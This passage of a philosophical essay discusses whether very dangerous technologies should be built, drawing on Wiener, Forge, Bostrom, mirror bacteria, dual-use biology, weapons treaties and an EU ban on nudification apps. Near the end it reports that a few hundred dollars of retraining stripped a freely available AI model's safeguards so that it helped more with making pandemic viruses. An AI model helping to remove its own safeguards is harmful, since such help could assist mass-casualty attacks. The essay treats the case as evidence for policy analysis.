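Whether a design is neutral between the people who might control it is a separate question. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN (2022) reported in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine* that they sent some of it more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where its new holders could not turn on the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. CNN's informant, a businessman from the Melitopol area, thought the holders might still sell the machines for spare parts.

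A remote lock that works against thieves can also work against the rightful owner. In 2010, more than a hundred drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop honking. Poulsen (2010), in *Hacker Disables More Than 100 Cars Remotely*, explains that the cars had been sold with devices that let the dealer immobilise them if the buyers fell behind on their payments. Police arrested a former employee of the dealership, who had allegedly got into the system with a colleague's account.

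Manufacturers may also have interests that conflict with their customers'. In 2023 the Polish security research group Dragon Sector said it had found code in trains made by Newag that automatically stopped them from running after they had spent time at a competitor's workshop. Newag denied having put it there.

These machines plainly favoured some controllers over others, but not every design does. A hammer's maker has no say in how it is used after the sale. The same was true of most cars before they had radios and computers that could receive commands, although their makers had already influenced how people would drive them by deciding how fast they could go. Makers could no longer exert that kind of influence once a car left the factory, whereas a remote lock lets somebody change their mind later.

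Someone who accepts the narrow rule might see a remote lock as a reason to build a dangerous thing after all, because the builder could switch the thing off if the wrong people took it. The builder would then have to consider who else might get hold of the switch, as a man laid off by the dealership apparently did in Austin.

### Whether non-neutrality supports a rule

Of the three claims, only the one about uses has a good chance of being true of every design. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, artifacts by definition have functions, so they serve some goals better than others. This applies to teaspoons as well as bombs, so a rule against building anything that isn't neutral would forbid teaspoons too. Lack of neutrality alone therefore can't make something wrong to build.

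Someone who gives up Pitt's thesis could still hold a weaker one, that a thing is neutral because its good and bad tendencies cancel out. Heyndels mentions this view but doubts that values can be added and subtracted in this way. An article from the education conference OEB compares this kind of neutrality to a ball that is still only because the forces on it are equal. If one force grows, the ball rolls. A technology that does as much good as harm in a peaceful country might do mostly harm in a civil war, so a builder could not rely on the balance lasting.

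Because designs are not neutral, their makers lose one of their excuses. Oberdiek (1990), in *Technology*, observes that people have excused scientists and engineers in two opposite ways, with some saying that technology follows its own laws and nobody can steer it, and others that users control it completely. Either view leaves the inventor with little responsibility. Both excuses are weak if designs change what people do and designers choose the designs.

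But inventors who can't use neutrality as an excuse don't therefore have a duty to stop. Morrow says his argument doesn't imply that society should control research. An invention's effects are hard to predict because they depend on people's preferences far into the future and on other inventions that nobody has thought of yet. He also fears that engineers would give up developing new things if society might punish them for uses they could not have imagined. He doesn't regard these reasons as decisive, and they are weaker when the harm is easy to foresee.

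The IEET essay adds that a design that isn't neutral can favour good outcomes as well as bad ones. Technology can make medicines cheaper and make it easier to catch fishing crews that exceed their quotas. A bias towards good should count as a reason to build something if a bias towards harm counts as a reason not to.

The view that designs are not neutral is more helpful to a maker choosing between designs than to one deciding whether to build at all. Morrow thinks that people can more often predict which version of an invention will have the best effects than whether the invention will be good overall. He imagines an online service with information about political candidates. If it is hard to use, lobbyists will put in the effort and most voters won't, so it will strengthen the lobbyists. An easier version would help ordinary voters. The designers can predict this without knowing whether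 the service will improve politics in the long run, and it gives them a reason to prefer the easier version. To conclude that they should build neither, they would need a further premise about how much harm the service could do or who would end up controlling it.

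## The view that very dangerous things should not be built for untrusted hands

In 1947 the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to help with research on guided missiles. A researcher at a large aircraft company had asked him for a paper he had written for the American government during the war. Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, replied that the company could ask the government, which owned the paper, but that he would not supply it. According to Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*, he had developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun during the war. But Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that giving people scientific information is not always innocent. He wrote that the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had found that such research ends by giving unlimited power to the people a scientist is "least inclined to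 trust" with it.

This is very nearly the narrow rule. Wiener objected to missiles because they could kill on a huge scale and he distrusted the people who would have them, not because missiles embody bad values or because other people would control them.

He was wrong about some of the facts. He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, but later ones could hit a bridge without hitting the hospital beside it. He also thought that spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain, yet no country has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945. The narrow rule can still be right despite such mistakes, because it requires only that the harm be possible and that the builder expect untrusted people to be in control. But a builder who gets the facts wrong may refuse to build things that the rule would allow.

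Wiener admitted that his refusal was partly a formality, since the company could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. In *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist paper *Labor Action*, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. That leaves open whether a refusal has to change anything to be right. Wiener also promised not to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists", and he had more control over the result of that decision.

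### How much harm the thing could do

Wiener knew who was asking for his paper, but most builders can't know who will have their invention in thirty years. They can at least study the invention. To apply the condition about harm, they must estimate the worst that anyone could do with it, which may be far worse than what most people will do.

Experts can get such estimates badly wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) recounts how the fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The worst case can also change after the builder has finished. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) points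 out that a germ deadly to one population may be harmless to another that has immunity.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when forecasts are uncertain and the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to the worst forecast than to the best. His reason, quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, was that nobody may ever stake the existence of humanity on the outcome of an action. He called his method a "heuristics of fear". *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works* (2004) explains that, in his view, people notice what something is worth only when they might lose it, so they should deliberately imagine the loss while they can still prevent it.

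Jonas's principle is plausible for bets that nobody could recover from. A man who gambles away half his savings can earn more, but nobody can make up for human extinction, and most of the people who would lose never agreed to the bet. But it is easy to invent terrible forecasts, including about what will happen if people don't build something. A laboratory that gives up work on a vaccine because someone might misuse it could leave the world defenceless against a plague. The principle therefore needs some test of which forecasts are credible enough to count.

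Even credible people can be too alarmed. Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that tiny self-replicating machines might destroy all life on Earth. He thought the breakthrough that would make them possible was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen in that time. The danger may still be real, but giving up useful chemistry in 2000 to avoid it would have provided very little protection.

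Jonas's principle also covers less than the narrow rule does. A bomb that could destroy one city doesn't put humanity's existence at stake, but a defender of the narrow rule can object to building it because it could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

### Who will control it

The narrow rule applies when a builder *expects* untrusted people to take control, which requires more than thinking it possible but less than certainty. A builder who thinks only about the first customer will usually underestimate this risk, because over thirty years governments fall, companies change owners and employees copy plans. Suppose a builder trusts the present holder completely, but each year there is a 3 per cent chance that control passes to someone the builder doesn't trust. The chance that this happens at least once in thirty years is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60 per cent.

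In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), the philosopher John Forge thinks the problem is worse for weapons, because a weapons researcher produces a design, and a design doesn't wear out. The paper starts with Mikhail Kalashnikov, who invented the AK-47 rifle in 1946. Sixty years later, Kalashnikov told *The Times* that he didn't worry when people used his guns for defence or national liberation, but that it distressed him to see them used on peaceful people. The rifles that North Vietnamese soldiers carried have probably rusted away, but factories can still make new ones for anybody. Enthusiasts still build the onager, an ancient catapult.

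Forge's other example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who pressed for research on an atomic bomb because he feared that the Nazis would make one. That was a good reason to start, but it no longer applied by the time the Manhattan Project had bombs ready, because Germany had surrendered. Szilard and others recommended demonstrating the bomb on an uninhabited island, but the government ignored them.

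Forge doubts that researchers could avoid the problem by designing only weapons suited to good purposes, because there may be no such weapons. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but it would also protect an aggressor from retaliation. A precise bomb is as useful to a pilot who wants to hit a hospital as to one who wants to spare it. Forge also rejects the excuse that researchers only do calculations and never hurt anyone. He argues that people who knowingly equip others to do harm, as weapons laboratories exist to do, need a justification for that harm too.

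In 2007 Forge still allowed weapons research when a country faced an immediate threat. He proposed that researchers keep the patents, license them only until the danger had passed and then have the remaining weapons destroyed, though he admitted that this might be utopian. Forge (2014) takes a stricter view, arguing that defence and deterrence can't justify weapons research at all, because its harms extend into the future in ways nobody can know. According to Leveringhaus's review of a later book by Forge, he holds that designing weapons is neither permissible nor excusable.

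But if nobody can know how people will use a design, nobody can know that most of its uses will be unjust. The next people to need the AK-47 might be defending themselves against an invasion. Forge could reply that anyone who hands out the means to kill must show that the killing will be justified, and that not knowing how the weapon will be used doesn't show this. That reply is reasonable in peacetime, but it is much harder to accept for an engineer whose city is under attack, because her neighbours will certainly die without the weapon and later victims are only a possibility.

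The narrow rule doesn't require so strong a claim. It doesn't forbid designing a rifle merely because the design will last, unless a rifle counts as something that could do very great harm. It relies on Forge's point that good intentions and a trustworthy first customer are weak evidence of who will control a thing later. This evidence is weakest when the thing is easy to copy. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, so a builder can predict roughly which governments might get one. Joy feared technologies that would require only knowledge, not rare materials or large factories. The builder of such a technology should expect nearly anyone to get it.

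### How far to trust the holders

A builder can't judge the character of people who will take charge in thirty years, some of whom are still children. The builder mostly has to trust institutions instead, such as the way a country chooses its leaders and the checks that can stop them from giving a disastrous order. Trust is also a matter of degree. A holder with a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing a weapon in any year would seem very trustworthy, but whether that is trustworthy enough depends on how many holders there are.

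Suppose *n* people or governments hold a thing, and each has the same yearly probability *p* of misusing it, whatever the others do. The chance that one holder does not misuse it in a year is 1 − *p*. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over several years, the exponent becomes *n* times the number of years. The table uses an invented value of 0.001 for *p*.

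| Number of holders | Chance of at least one misuse in 1 year | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 8.6% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 63% | more than 99.99% | practically 100% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Suppose each had a 0.001 probability of misusing them in a given year, a figure chosen for illustration and not as an estimate. For a thousand holders to be as safe as those nine, each would need a yearly probability of misuse of about 1 in 111,000. It is hard to see how anyone could know a stranger well enough to be confident of that.

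When enough people hold a thing, their trustworthiness makes little difference to whether somebody misuses it. If the thousand holders were each half as likely to misuse it, the chance of at least one misuse in ten years would still be about 99.3 per cent. The builder should then assume that somebody will misuse it and ask how much harm one misuse can do. If one misuse can kill at most ten people, the thousand holders will kill at most about ten people a year on average, and a government can restrict the thing after the first deaths. If one misuse can kill a hundred million people, restricting the thing afterwards will not save them. A widely held thing therefore falls outside the narrow rule when the harm from each use has a low limit.

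The total harm can still be large when the ceiling is low. With a billion holders instead of a thousand, the same figures would give up to ten million deaths a year. The narrow rule might still not apply, but those deaths would be an excellent reason not to build the thing.

The calculation also makes assumptions that are often false. Some holders are more likely to misuse the thing than others. If one of the nine had a 50 per cent chance of misusing it, the total would be at least 50 per cent, however trustworthy the other eight were. Holders also affect one another. Nuclear states may hold back because they fear retaliation, but one attack could set off a war. Even a small number of holders is not always safe. Bostrom imagines a world in which whichever side launched its nuclear missiles first would survive almost unharmed. Two cautious governments might then each attack for fear that the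 other was about to.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, makes the argument about numbers with a thought experiment. Suppose that when Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he had realised that anybody could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He couldn't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling some of them why. If the government closed physics departments, students would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Confiscating all the glass would take years. Meanwhile nihilists, extortionists and people who were just curious would destroy city after city.

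Most people would never do this, but in a large enough population a few would. Bostrom compares two other cases to show that the danger depends on both how much effort an attack takes and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could use that year to make a disease that would kill billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years. He also thinks halving the number of people willing to commit such acts might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the technology might be so destructive that the remaining half, or even one person, would be enough.

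Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world greatly changes how it is governed. At present, police can't stop every small group from doing something terrible, states can't reliably solve problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

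His remedies differ from the narrow rule. He thinks stopping technological development in general is unrealistic and would be a catastrophe, so he looks mainly to much stronger policing and global governance. But he favours giving up some projects. For example, he advises against research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for bomb material becoming easier to produce. He also recommends developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against.

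Distrust of one holder can also lead people to do something worse. In a parable in *Should AI Be Open?*, a blog essay, a group of rich and learned people in the 1920s worry that one nation will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a kind that anyone can build from the parts of a Model T engine and send instructions to every household. A bomb built slightly wrong destroys half the world, and within a week the whole world has been destroyed. The group prevented a monopoly, but a monopoly would have been much safer. A builder who applies the narrow rule therefore shouldn't assume that sharing a dangerous thing with everyone is better than leaving it to one government.

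### Giving things up before they exist

Joy went further than Bostrom and called for "relinquishment" of technologies that are too dangerous, which would mean limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. He considered building defences instead but thought they would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. His precedent was the American decision to stop developing biological weapons. As he tells it, the weapons would take enormous effort to create, but others could then easily copy them, and they might end up with terrorists or rogue states, so the government decided that the country would be safer without them. The government presumably trusted itself with the weapons, so its decision fits the narrow rule mainly because of who might hold them later.

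The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a large programme to make them. Joy accepted that it would be even harder to check whether companies had given up a technology with profitable civilian uses. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply to his essay, called his thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic.

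Scientists are now trying something like it with mirror bacteria. Many molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use only the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that one might infect people, animals and plants, because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules and might miss it. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it, so it could spread like an invasive species.

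The 38 scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, some of these scientists had won a $3 million government grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. People who give up their own project have less reason than most to exaggerate its dangers, though this doesn't prove them right.

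The case fits the narrow rule well. A careful laboratory could make a mirror bacterium that depended on a nutrient not found in nature. But Adamala and colleagues argue that once it existed, someone else could fairly easily remove the safeguard or use the published method to make a version without one. The first builder's trustworthiness would therefore offer little protection. The argument is also partly about accidents, which happen in the most secure laboratories too, so it would apply even to builders who trusted everyone's intentions.

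Besides warning of the danger, they argue that mirror bacteria would have few benefits, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules by other means. This makes mirror bacteria unusually easy to give up. If the bacteria were the only cure for a common cancer, the narrow rule would still forbid building them, but many more people would object to it.

Ecoticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee also recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step towards government action. But Think Global Health argues that restraint among scientists is not enough, because it would be hard to stop a determined bad actor once the technology was feasible. *A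 U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start work on laws and treaties now, because they take a long time, and treat countermeasures as a limited fallback.

Mirror life was still hypothetical in July 2026, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) found that preventing it was proving harder than it might seem. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect it. Detection might help people contain a small outbreak, but Adamala and colleagues doubt that any countermeasure could stop mirror bacteria from spreading through the world's ecosystems.

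### Vague words

A critic might object that "could" and "very great" are too vague to guide anyone. In the loosest sense, even a pencil could do very great harm, because a tyrant could use one to sign an order for a massacre, although his power comes from his army and he could give the same order aloud. The defender needs a stricter sense, in which a thing could do such harm only if the people likely to hold it could realistically use it that way with the resources they could get.

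It is harder to say how much harm counts as very great. Bostrom counts an event as devastating civilisation if it is at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of the world's population or cutting the world's economic output by more than half for over a decade. This is fairly precise, but 15 per cent is more than a billion people. One atomic bomb would kill far fewer, yet the view's defender uses nuclear weapons as the clearest case of what not to build. A threshold closer to the destruction of a city would suit the narrow rule better.

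Any exact threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but people can follow vague rules when the cases are clear. Nobody can say exactly what speed is reckless, but driving past a school at a hundred miles an hour is certainly reckless. The defender could also replace the threshold with a scale, so that the worse the possible harm, the smaller the chance of misuse needed to rule out building. This avoids an arbitrary line, but two builders who agree about everything else can disagree about where on the scale to stop.

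### Small contributions to great harms

Vagueness may be less of a problem than the fact that many harmless inventions contribute to great harms. In Bostrom's story people make bombs from glass and batteries, but it would be absurd to blame the inventor of glass. In a 1955 passage that Nielsen quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them. If the narrow rule covered everything that contributes to a catastrophe, it would forbid most of science.

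The defender can reply that the test is whether an invention removes the last serious obstacle to doing great harm. Enriching uranium is one of the main obstacles to making a bomb, so a cheap way to do it would put bombs within reach of many more people, while a better kind of window glass would not. Adamala and colleagues similarly would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but they want no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules, which may lead to useful drugs.

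Scientists disagree about where to draw such lines. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in *Nature* that included a commentary on whether research into mirror-image molecular biology should stop. The line also moves as science advances, because work that is harmless today may leave the next person with only one obstacle to remove. Joy feared this kind of progress, in which each step is sensible but the steps together create great danger. A rule for individual builders may restrain only the last one, who can fairly complain that everyone before her was free to go ahead. Funders and governments are better placed to see the whole sequence and stop it earlier.

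Harm can also build up from many small uses. Bostrom imagines a world in which greenhouse gases warm the climate several times more than they really do, raising temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees. Ordinary people driving to work would then help to devastate civilisation, though none could do it alone or would need to be wicked. The narrow rule doesn't forbid building cars even in that world if its defender counts only the harm one holder could do. Adding up the harm from all holders may lead the rule to forbid cars in that world, but also makes it much less clear that the rule permits them in ours.

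## The view that harms and benefits should be weighed and the design changed

The narrow rule leaves out how much good a thing would do and whether its builder could make a safer version. People who write about the ethics of dual-use research usually think both matter. A scientist with a dangerous idea can often change the experiment, hold back part of the results or wait until there is a defence, so she rarely has to choose between going ahead as planned and giving up.

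### The dilemma in biology

Two events in 2001 made policymakers pay attention to this kind of research. Australian scientists were trying to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically overrun parts of the country. They added a single gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally produced one that killed even mice that were vaccinated or naturally resistant. The same change might make smallpox, a related virus, deadlier and harder to vaccinate against. Later that year, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to American senators and media figures. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the letters infected 22 people, five of whom died.

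The mousepox experiment is the main example in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007). Its first author, Seumas Miller, is a different philosopher from Boaz Miller, who wrote about death camps and bridges. The scientists had good reason to do the work, because plagues of mice do real damage, and good reason not to, because terrorists might copy the method. Well-meaning researchers face this dilemma because the danger comes from what other people might do.

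Miller and Selgelid presume that research is permissible, since free inquiry is a human right and knowledge improves health. But they think the right to life can override this presumption, and they assume that research aimed at stockpiling or using biological weapons is always wrong. For most other dangerous research, they would weigh the intended benefits against the danger, which they roughly measure as the probability of a bad outcome times its severity.

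They also warn against treating the options as fixed. If the choice seems to be between publishing a dangerous result and suppressing it, a journal might publish it without the details needed to repeat the experiment, and give those details only to people with security clearance. They call this approach "designing-in ethics" and admit that it won't always work. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* similarly expects scientists to consider whether another line of research could bring similar benefits at less risk.

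### The comparison as a formula

The philosopher Thomas Douglas examines a more exact way of weighing in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (Douglas, 2013). The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If a coin toss wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails, its expected value is $2.50. The same method can be applied to building something:

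Net value of building = (*B*₁ − *B*₀) − (*H*₁ − *H*₀)

*B*₁ is the expected benefit if the builder goes ahead, and *B*₀ is the expected benefit if she doesn't. *H*₁ and *H*₀ are the expected harms in the same two cases. The subtraction matters because some of the benefit and harm might occur without her.

In Douglas's example, a scientist could find out how to make a flu virus spread through the air between people. Her discovery would have a 50 per cent chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 per cent chance of leading to a terrorist attack that kills 100,000 people. Nobody else will make the discovery, so *B*₀ and *H*₀ are both zero. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 5,000, or 2,500 lives saved, and the expected harm is 0.05 × 100,000, or 5,000 lives lost. The expected harm exceeds the expected benefit by 2,500 lives, so she should not do the project.

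Now suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that another team would make the same discovery without her, with the same consequences, and that if they did, her making it too would add nothing. *B*₀ is then 2,000 and *H*₀ is 4,000, so her going ahead still causes a net loss, but the loss falls to 500 lives.

Douglas points out that people who think they face two options often have more. The table adds a third option, in which the scientist tells only a few vaccine developers what she found. The probabilities for this option are invented.

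| Option | Chance of vaccine | Chance of attack | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon the project | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish everything | 50% | 5% | 2,500 | 5,000 | −2,500 |
| Tell only vaccine developers | 40% | 1% | 2,000 | 1,000 | +1,000 |

On these figures, telling only the developers is better than either publishing or giving up, even though it makes the vaccine less likely.

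Some of these quantities are much easier to estimate than others. Doctors can often predict roughly how many lives a vaccine would save, because they have records of who catches a disease and who dies of it. Miller and Selgelid would ask biologists whether an experiment is likely to produce something dangerous, public health experts how many people an attack would kill, and security experts how likely an attack is. The last question is the hardest to answer. As *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* observes, predicting how people will misuse a piece of knowledge is hard without unusual insight into their minds and plans.

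The answer often depends on that figure. In Douglas's example, the expected harms and benefits of publishing everything are equal if the chance of an attack is 2.5 per cent, so the scientist should publish at 2 per cent but not at 3. Probably no security expert could tell a 2 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one. But an expert might well know that telling only the developers is much safer than full publication, which fits Morrow's point about choosing between versions of an invention.

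### Forbidding purposes

Governments can also try to keep a thing's benefits by forbidding harmful purposes and leaving the thing itself legal. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons do this with what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The Chemical Weapons Convention counts toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if their types and quantities are "consistent with such purposes".

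For example, water companies use chlorine to make water safe to drink, and armies have used it to choke people. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks becomes a chemical weapon if a militia steals it to gas a village, even though the chlorine hasn't changed. The condition about quantities makes it harder to lie about intentions, because a small waterworks with enough chlorine for a large city would have to explain why it had so much.

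The convention's lists of particular chemicals determine what inspectors check, but they do not define chemical weapons (OPCW, 2019). Chlorine isn't on them. A definition based on purpose can also cover poisons that nobody has invented yet, as the arms-control website The Trench explains. A list would need constant additions to do this.

Even this treaty considers design as well as purpose. It also counts as weapons any munitions specifically designed to kill or injure people with toxic chemicals, with no exception for peaceful purposes. There is little reason to make one, since munitions such as chlorine shells have almost no peaceful use.

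The general purpose criterion is mainly about what the holder of a chemical intends. A chlorine manufacturer with innocent intentions worries instead that someone else will steal or misuse its product. The convention addresses this risk by requiring governments to take "necessary measures" so that people use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* gives the example of policies that keep chemicals secure and make them harder to divert. Preventing misuse therefore depends largely on guards, licences and inspections, and the factories can stay open.

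The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans germs and toxins unless a country can justify their type and quantity by a "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful" purpose. Miller and Selgelid object that no international organisation checks whether countries obey the rule, and that the word "protective" leaves room for work that looks very like making weapons. Quantity may also be a poor test of purpose, since a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large one.

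A rule about purposes is a poor safeguard against things that could cause a catastrophe after one theft or accident. A biologist who wanted to make a mirror bacterium for medical research would have a peaceful purpose, and a small sample would be consistent with that purpose. The general purpose criterion would apparently let her go ahead, but by the time someone else decided to use the bacterium for harm, it might be too late to stop them. Governments can tolerate occasional failures of the rule with chlorine because each one does limited harm.

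### Banning what is built for misuse

The European Union chose to regulate products when it banned AI "nudification" apps, which can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It covers child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual or intimate material depicting identifiable people who have not consented.

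It would be natural to assume that the law bans apps made for this purpose and leaves general image generators alone. But the text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) goes further. It forbids companies to put an AI system on the market in either of these cases:

1. The system's intended purpose is to generate the banned material.
2. The material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

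A general image generator can therefore be illegal even if its makers oppose such pictures. To sell it lawfully, they have to take precautions such as removing certain images from the training data, teaching the system to refuse requests and filtering what it produces. They also have to correct misuse they observe or that people report. A user breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. If a company releases a generator without these precautions, the company breaks the law, but someone who uses it to edit a lamp-post out of a holiday photograph does not.

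The ban also restricts release more than invention. According to the regulation's preamble, it should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. A company can build a capable system in its laboratory but must add safeguards before selling it.

The European rule is a compromise between two positions on general-purpose technology. Andrew Ng would have governments regulate applications such as guided bombs, but not general-purpose technology such as electric motors. The European rule bans applications comparable to the bomb, but it also holds the maker of a general-purpose technology responsible for misuse that is foreseeable and easy. The maker is not liable if the misuse would take significant technical work. That limit is sensible if the person who does the work is the one who makes the product dangerous.

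The narrow rule would hardly apply to nudification apps, because one fake picture can humiliate someone but cannot devastate a city. Lawmakers who weigh harms and benefits can still require a filter, since millions of people could make such pictures and filtering them out takes very little away from honest users.

According to the regulation's preamble, safeguards needn't be perfect, and are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of someone making it. That standard may be good enough for fake nudes, but a few failures could be unacceptable if the harm were a pandemic. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) reports a finding by the biologist Kevin Esvelt that a few hundred dollars was enough to retrain a freely available AI model to give far more help with making pandemic viruses. A safeguard that people can remove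 so cheaply does little to limit who can misuse the model.

### Developing protection first

Another approach is to change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up those that protect people and, where possible, slowing down dangerous ones until the protection is ready. Nielsen traces the term for this, "differential technological development", to a 2002 paper by Bostrom.

Suppose that, in Douglas's example, governments first stockpiled a drug that would cut the deaths in an attack from 100,000 to 20,000. The expected harm of the research would fall from 5,000 lives to 1,000. If the vaccine still saved as many people as before, the research would have a net benefit of 1,500 lives, even though the discovery and the chance of an attack were unchanged. Someone who objected to the research before the drug was stockpiled could consistently support it afterward.

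Miller and Selgelid recommend a similar approach for a scientist who accidentally discovers an easy way to make a microbe as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. They say she should tell only the experts who could develop a vaccine or treatment, and the details should stay secret at least until one is widely available. Unlike permanent censorship, this would eventually let other scientists use the discovery.

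Protection can work even when harm is very cheap to cause. Nielsen's example is fire, which one person can start for nothing and can do billions of dollars of damage. Americans can live with this danger because they spend heavily on preventing it, often in ways they hardly notice, such as the materials in their walls. He cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection and lost $55 billion to fire. But people developed these defences over thousands of years, and he doubts that anyone could count on similar ones against something a few orders of magnitude more destructive.

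Researchers also can't always develop the protection without the danger. Smallpox is an encouraging case, since the vaccine comes from a different and much milder virus. Scientists who wanted to destroy the last laboratory stocks of smallpox argued that they could keep making the vaccine without them. Their opponents wanted to keep the virus in case the disease returned, for example from bodies frozen in the Arctic, and to learn more about infection in general. Destroying the stocks would not remove the danger completely, because researchers have published the virus's genetic sequence and someone might use it to rebuild the virus.

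The anthrax case was more difficult. Miller and Selgelid describe a secret American project in early 2001, called Jefferson, that involved producing a vaccine-resistant strain to reproduce results Russian researchers had published in 1997. The project was meant for defence, but a foreign government could reasonably have seen it as weapons research. Miller and Selgelid think such work needs some evidence of a real threat. If a dangerous microbe exists only in a scientist's imagination, making it to defend against it is unnecessary and too risky.

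Even harmless protective work may not get done, because it is often less profitable. Nielsen says it tends to be less well paid and less prestigious than building AI models. A company can sell a more capable model, but a defence that protects everybody also protects people who never paid for it. Governments and charities would probably have to fund much of this work.

### Unprecedented harms

Weighing harms against benefits is least reliable when the harms have never happened. Suppose a discovery would certainly save 2,500 lives but might also let someone start a pandemic that kills a billion people. The expected deaths equal the lives saved if the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 400,000. If the chance is 1 in 4,000, the expected loss is 250,000 lives, a hundred times the benefit. Nobody has the records to tell these probabilities apart, so someone could justify almost any decision by choosing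 a different guess.

Douglas doesn't try to refute this objection. He asks how much of the method would survive if it and several others were right. He answers that people could still treat the result as an imperfect guide, and could prefer an option whose consequences are better understood to a riskier one with the same expected value. He describes a finding that is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. Publishing it and keeping it secret both have an expected value of zero, but only publishing it could leave people 100 units worse off, and some philosophers think this makes secrecy the right choice.

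The narrow rule also requires a builder to estimate what a thing could do and who is likely to control it, but these estimates can be much rougher. A builder may not know whether the chance of misuse is 1 in 4,000 or 1 in 400,000, but still know that a thousand strangers will have the thing and that one of them could use it to kill millions. So it seems reasonable to weigh harms and benefits when the possible harms are familiar or limited, and to rely more on the narrow rule as they approach catastrophe. Some benefits will be lost this way, because the rule will occasionally forbid something that would have turned out well.

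### Who does the weighing

The people who know most about a new technology are usually building it, and many of them will profit if it goes ahead. They may overrate its benefits without being dishonest. Douglas lists several relevant biases, including tendencies to exaggerate outcomes that affect oneself and to underestimate harms to large numbers of people, and a company's directors could easily have both.

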